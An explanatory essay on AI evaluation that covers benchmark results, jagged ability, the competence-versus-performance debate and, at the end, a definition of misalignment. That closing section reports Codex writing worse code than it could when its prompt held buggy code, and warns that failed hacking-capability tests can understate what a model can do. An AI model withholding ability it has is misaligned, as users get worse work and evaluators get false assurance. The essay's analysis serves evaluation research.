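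There appear to be no published ActiveVision scores for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is Humanity's First Exam, because many of its questions include a picture. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering all four variants correctly on every attempt in 92.4% of the question groups. But counting a few mugs for that exam is much easier than tracing a tangled rope for ActiveVision, so newer models could do well on the exam and still fail most of ActiveVision.

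### Jagged ability

Claude Fable 5 scored 81.9% on SimpleBench but 3.5% on ActiveVision, a result no one would have expected from the SimpleBench score alone. People find both tests easy, and the nine people who took SimpleBench scored lower than the three who took ActiveVision.

The contrast with mathematics is even larger. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. It scored lower, 83.6%, on SimpleBench, whose questions are written for people with a high-school education. Kelly and colleagues also list a formally verified advance on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

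If we arranged tasks from easiest to hardest for people, a typical person's success rate would fall along the line, but a model's would rise and fall in ways that do not follow human difficulty. People call this jagged ability. Kelly and colleagues trace the phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and by Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

Models' abilities look jagged when we rank tasks by how hard they are for people. If we ranked them by how hard they are for a pocket calculator, human abilities would look jagged too, since people can recognise a friend's face but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers. When a new employee succeeds at a hard task, that is good evidence that they can do easier ones, and users tend to assume the same of models. But proving a famous conjecture is poor evidence that a model can read a wiring diagram, and miscounting mugs is poor evidence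 that it cannot do mathematics.

A model can also improve on average without its performance becoming more even across tasks. From 2024 to 2026, a large gap on everyday text questions nearly closed. In July 2026, a large gap remained in following lines through pictures, and the best models' performance on text had been a poor predictor of it.

### How the two predictions have held up

Alexander's prediction about the listed problems has been accurate so far. GPT-4 solved all 15 within about three years of Marcus's first list, and rising scores on SimpleBench show that models also improved on questions that few people outside the project had seen.

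It is less clear that size was the reason for the improvement, as the full title of Alexander's post, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, suggested it would be. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest chat model when it came out in February 2025, scored 34.5% on SimpleBench. That was nearly twice GPT-4o's score, which fits Alexander's view, but o1-preview, which was trained to reason before answering, had scored 41.7% five months earlier. Developers changed the models' size, data and training together, so the leaderboard scores don't separate their effects. Turning on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score only from 44.9% to 46.4%.

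It is too early to tell whether his forecast for 2030 will prove right. The best models now seem close to meeting it on short text questions, but results on the altered riddles and impossible errands show that many models from the first half of 2026 were not close.

Marcus was right that simple failures would continue after GPT-4. They were still quite easy to find in May and June 2026, when Kelly and colleagues wrote 321 new elementary questions, each of which at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. That requirement was easy to meet because one of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. By November, the best models seldom got the exam's questions wrong.

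The evidence is weaker for Marcus's claim that an unrepaired fault lies behind all these failures. If developers had only patched individual examples, scores on private questions should not have doubled. New failures in a different area also do not show that the old fault has survived. A model may trace a rope poorly because of how it processes images, rather than because of what it knows about the world. However, his bet was about basically the same architecture with more data, and he made an exception for language models combined with symbolic systems. A model that writes and runs its own programs arguably fits that exception, so its successes do not clearly count against him.

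A prediction that someone will find failures is also very hard to disprove, because it holds for any imperfect system. It would be more useful to measure how many new questions a tester has to write, without trying them on the model first, before the model gets one wrong. Rojas reports that Google's current contest runs for three weeks and offers $50,000 in prizes for simple tasks that the leading models still fail. The contest will probably produce many such tasks, but unless entrants also record the questions that the models got right, nobody will know how hard the failures were to find.

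## The dispute over what failures show about understanding

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about how long models would keep making simple mistakes and about what those mistakes show. Marcus took failures on easy problems as evidence that a model does not understand what it writes. He later joined a group of linguists and psychologists who asked models and people the same easy questions.

### Who kissed whom

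In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues asked seven models 40 questions about short texts. In one text, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. The texts used common verbs and contained no negation or pronouns. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word. The researchers also had 400 people each answer half of the questions three times. They tested the models between December 2023 and February 2024, for a revised version of the paper. The abstract gives a total of 26,680 responses, but the 24,000 from people and 1,680 from models add up to 25,680.

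As a group, the models did no better than chance. They varied widely, though. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. The published coefficients imply that a typical person had about a 96% chance of answering a typical question correctly. The researchers' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who understands ordinary sentences can answer simple questions about them, whatever the names and however often someone asks.
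2. The models often answered such questions wrongly and changed their answers when asked again.
3. Nothing about the test or the conditions explains these failures.
4. So the models do not understand the sentences.

The potemkin argument has the same shape, with a correct definition followed by a failure to apply it.

The first premise is too strict even for people, since only 51 of the 400 participants answered everything correctly. Dentella and colleagues attribute the human errors to limits on mental processing and differences in interpretation. In one text, Molly kissed Donna, and the question was whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer was "no", but some people think of a kiss as mutual. This explanation is reasonable, but if it excuses human errors, we have to check whether similar explanations excuse some of the models' errors. The argument then depends mostly on the third premise.

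The second premise is true, but the models' answers were less random than "at chance" suggests. If each reply were a coin toss, a model would give the same answer all three times on 25% of the questions. Bard, the least stable model, did so on 66%, and Falcon on 83%. The models therefore either favoured one answer or responded consistently to something in the question, even if it was often the wrong thing.

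The third premise is the weakest, because the models' scores depended so much on the instructions that they don't measure understanding alone. The coefficients imply that a typical model was right about 69% of the time when told to use one word and 44% when free to write more. People did equally well both ways. Marking may explain part of the difference, because in the one-word version the researchers ignored anything that followed the first relevant word.

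Some of the errors are still hard to excuse. One text stated that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and Gemini replied at length that it could not tell whether Franck had been read to without more information, such as what John was reading. Gemini clearly failed to use what the text said. But one such failure does not show that Gemini has no understanding of language, because the human results show that people who understand language also make mistakes.

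Dentella and colleagues anticipate the objection that the models should be judged by the best one. They compare ChatGPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes and correctly conclude that it did worse, but the other 349 people also did worse than those 51.

### How to ask a model about grammar

The comprehension test was partly a response to critics. In an earlier study, three of the same researchers asked models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and concluded that the models tended to answer "yes" and could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that this method also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. Many people speak a language well without being able to describe its grammar.

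They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two a model assigned a higher probability. It was almost always the grammatical sentence, except in cases of centre embedding, where clauses sit inside other clauses, as in "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack". People judged those sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time.

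The original study had also let models reply freely while people pressed one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the instructions that people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people under the original marking scheme, although two older models stayed near chance. The marking scheme was questionable, since it counted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted them.

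Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected in the title of their reply to "applying different evaluation standards" to people and models. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) adds that a model can give a faulty sentence a low probability without recognising the fault, and that researchers cannot test people by measuring such probabilities. These are fair objections to comparing probabilities, but they are much weaker against the rerun, in which people and models had the same instructions and the same two options.

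The rerun does not rebut the results of the later comprehension test, however, because that test had no questions about grammar. Dentella and colleagues chose ordinary questions to avoid this criticism.

### When a failure is not an inability

The critics' broader argument can also be set out in steps:

1. A test result depends on the ability being tested and on the conditions of the test.
2. Bad conditions can make a system fail even if it has the ability.
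3. Conditions that suit people may not suit models.
4. So a failure under conditions that suit people does not by itself show that a model lacks the ability.

Psychologists learned from infants and animals that a failure doesn't always show a lack of knowledge. A baby drops its toys as if it knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of its hands. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which suggests that they do know something about gravity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to argue that machines deserve "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the limits of each kind of mind. Some failures do show a lack of knowledge, as when an English speaker cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin.

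Firestone suggests comparing machines and people by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, some image-recognition networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so the networks' answers had seemed strange partly because of the list.

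### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this reasoning to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions avoid the question of whether a model "knows" anything. Millière and Rathkopf call it a bias to assume that a failure always shows a missing competence, and they distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent system fail.

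**Auxiliary task demands** are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as stating a judgment about grammar. They can differ between the people and the models being compared. In one study, people beat models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

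**Computational bottlenecks** limit how much work a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. In one problem, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the answer after a few repetitions, but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

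**Mechanistic interference** occurs when a model has learned a working method but another process disrupts it. Researchers found this in small networks trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks had learned a general method, but memorised answers still interfered with their results on new sums. Later in training, the memorised answers faded and the results improved. A model that gives a famous puzzle's original answer to an altered version may have a similar problem, but nobody has traced such interference in a large commercial model.

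The examples support the claim that failures can hide abilities, but they don't settle what counts as "ideal conditions". Allowing extra computation is fair when testing whether a model can solve a problem at all, but not when testing whether it can answer at once, as a voice assistant must.

### Where a model's competence would be

Hu and Levy (2023) offer a more specific answer in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model treats "keys" as plural, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

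Hu and Levy tested six models in two ways, by reading the probabilities the models assign to sentences and by prompting them with questions. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy propose that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models, the probabilities a model assigns to sentences are its competence and its replies to prompts are its performance.

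The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a model's failures are always failures of competence. A tired or hurried person can recover from a mistake with more time, but in Katzir's view extra time doesn't help a model. Reasoning models have since undermined this argument, because they often do better when they write more before answering. The argument still applies to a model that gets the same question wrong however much it writes.

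The proposal works well for grammar, because a model that assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences will usually write them too. It is less useful for a question about who deceived whom, where the dispute is about the reply itself.

### Can sampling show that knowledge is absent?

People who experimented with GPT-3 in 2020 often found that a better prompt turned a failure into a success. This led to a maxim that sampling a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. On this view, a model should be judged by whether any prompt gets it to succeed.

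The first half of the maxim needs qualifying because a success can be luck. If a question has two possible answers and a tester tries ten prompts, a model that guesses each time will be right at least once in 99.9% of such tests. The tester may also give away the answer without meaning to. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hooves. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was relying on the questioner's unconscious signals to know when to stop tapping.

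Someone who rewrites a prompt until a model answers correctly can do much the same thing. The tester knows the right answer, so they stop rewriting when the model gives it. To guard against this, the tester should keep the successful prompt unchanged and try it on new questions, including some with the opposite answer.

Failures can't logically prove that a model lacks an ability, but repeated sampling can show that success is rare. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail 300 independent attempts in a row only about 5% of the time. After 300 failures, a tester can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1% for prompts of that kind. A different kind of prompt might still work, but it is up to those who believe this to find one.

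### What would refute a claim of competence?

A critic can object that this makes claims of competence impossible to refute, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on the prompt, the format or the time allowed, and can always try another prompt.

The objection works against defenders who name the obstacle only after each failure, but not against those who name it beforehand and predict what will happen without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. The tester removes one possible obstacle and expects a model with the ability to pass 90% of the time and a model without it to pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability drops from 50% to 10%. If it fails again after the tester removes a second, unrelated obstacle, the probability drops to about 1%. These failures don't strictly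 disprove that the model has the ability, but few scientific claims are ever strictly disproved.

Some claims of competence have failed even after researchers removed an obstacle to performance. A chimpanzee cannot pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs but never learned the grammar. Firestone also describes image-recognition networks that could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Poor eyesight, unfamiliar labels and an unsuitable task could not explain this, so Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep.

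Claims about infants have failed too. In 2007, researchers reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Mitchell recounts that a second group noticed the climbing puppet bounced at the top after being helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose the two puppets equally often. The original researchers disputed this result, but in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

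Several results would count against a language model's competence. Paired tests might show that its answers stay the same when the fact that should decide them changes. The model might still fail when given worked examples, more computation and a format it handles well on other tasks. Or it might succeed only through a shortcut, and fail when researchers remove the shortcut.

The harder disputes are about which of a task's demands are part of the ability being tested. In one puzzle, the string "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver must change "pqrs" in the same way. GPT-3 and its successors did well on such puzzles. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against the models having a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version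 requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible.

Having a program do the counting can show whether the model does better, but not whether counting was part of the task. Counting is a separate demand if "analogy" means seeing that the last letter moves one place forward, but it is part of the task if "analogy" means producing the right string in an unfamiliar alphabet. The two sides could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model has the ability, so they should define it before the test.

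The charge of being irrefutable also applies to the opposing view. Dentella and colleagues cite arguments that no system can learn meaning from the statistics of text, and compare a model to a painter who copies a face from photographs without knowing the person. If those arguments are right, a perfect score would not have shown understanding either, and the results on the 40 questions are irrelevant. Anyone who offers the failures as evidence against understanding has to accept that successes would have been evidence for it.

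### An ability that works only sometimes

Even if a model passes the test for competence, it may be too unreliable to be called competent. GPT-5's chat version could subtract decimals, but it failed on a simple equation so often that no one would trust it to solve such equations.

People can have a skill and still sometimes fail when they use it. A basketball player who makes 80% of free throws can shoot. But a driver who stops at only 97% of red lights is not competent, even if they understand what a red light means, because driving requires stopping nearly every time. The same failure rate can therefore be compatible with understanding and still rule out competence.

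It also matters whether anyone can predict the failures. A model that adds numbers correctly up to six digits and fails beyond that has an ability with a known limit. But if it fails on some six-digit sums for no visible reason, a user has to check every answer, and saying "it can add" leaves out what the user most needs to know. Reporting a success rate and the test conditions is more informative than saying that a model can or cannot do a task.

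Millière and Rathkopf define competence as what a model can do under ideal conditions, which suits researchers who want to know what a model has learned. A user works under ordinary conditions and needs to know how often the model will be right. Much of the dispute comes from using the word "competence" for both ability under ideal conditions and reliability in ordinary use.

### A competence unlike the human one

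A third position is that models have real abilities that work differently from ours:

1. An ability is a general and flexible way of succeeding at a task, not a particular way of doing it.
2. Some models succeed generally and flexibly by methods that people do not use.
3. So those models have the ability, though they may fail where people would not.

Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that any method unlike the human one is not a real competence "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that had learned a general procedure for addition could add, even if no person had ever used that procedure, whereas a model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

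The first premise is sensible, but the second has to be shown for each task. Mitchell describes an experiment with ConceptARC, a simpler version of the ARC puzzles about coloured grids. When the models produced a correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models received the colours as numbers, and in one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini's rule depended on those numbers.

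Such a rule might be an unfamiliar but workable method, or a shortcut that happens to fit the examples. Assigning different numbers to the colours would show which it is, because a rule about shapes would still work. It would be careless to call every odd method a different kind of intelligence, or to dismiss a method because it is odd. Even if a model works differently from a person, its wrong answers are still wrong, and knowing about the difference doesn't help a user who asked for a rhyme and got a word that does not rhyme.

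Comparisons can also be unfair to models if they exaggerate what people can do. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation". Examples include comparing ChatGPT-4 with only the participants who made no mistakes, and treating the car wash question as one that everybody gets right, when more than a quarter of people chose to walk. Giving people the same test and reporting how they did corrects this bias. The results can still favour people, as they did in the comprehension test.

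These complications are a reason to replace "Does it understand?" with narrower questions. The table applies some of these questions to the text in which John deceived Mary and Mary deceived Lucy.

| Narrower question | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the right fact? | Have John deceive Lucy instead, so that the answer changes to "no" |
| Does the ability carry over to other cases? | Change the names, the verb and the order of the sentences |
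| How much computation does it need? | Compare immediate answers with answers after written steps |
| Can the model recognise a mistake? | Show it a wrong answer with a reason and ask it to check |
| Does it use the fact without a reminder? | Ask whom Lucy has reason to distrust |

The single word "understanding" works well enough for people because the answers to these questions tend to go together for them, but in models the answers often differ. A defender of the first argument could reply that this mismatch is exactly what a lack of understanding looks like. That may be a fair use of the word, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do next, whereas each of the narrower answers does.

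### Cannot or does not

The distinction between a missing and an unused ability also matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes computer programs, defines a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. Under this definition, a model that fails because it lacks the ability is incompetent but not misaligned.

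Codex itself met the definition, because it wrote worse code than it could when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs. Pretraining would lead us to expect this, since files with bugs in them tend to contain more bugs. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider in larger, more capable models.

If a model lacks an ability, the remedy is better training data, more computation, a tool, or a decision not to use the model for that task, but if it has the ability and doesn't use it, the remedy is to change what training rewards or how people prompt the model. Confusing the two problems can do harm. Developers who reward confident answers from a model that lacks the facts teach it to guess, and teaching more facts to a model that already has them leaves the cause of the error in place.

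Under the definition's broad sense of "capable", a model has an ability if a better prompt, a small amount of further training or a change to its internal workings can bring the ability out without adding a new one. It is hard to check whether a new ability has been added. Further training removed nearly all of GPT-4o's errors in counting the letter "r". The original errors might count as misalignment if the training brought out an existing ability, but they were incompetence if it taught the model to count. The training also helped with "m" but hardly with "a", which doesn't fit either account neatly.

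The second condition is that the model can tell what the user wants. A model that answers an altered puzzle as if it were the famous one may be able to solve both but have misjudged which one the user meant. By this definition, it is misaligned only if it could have judged correctly. "Misaligned" does not imply that the model has hostile aims.

The harm from misjudging whether a model has an ability depends on the ability. A company that wants a model to do its accounts should treat the model as unable to do arithmetic until it does so consistently. A developer testing whether a model can break into computer systems should treat even an occasional success as a sign that the model has the ability. The model's failure in such a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, because someone else may later find a prompt that they missed.
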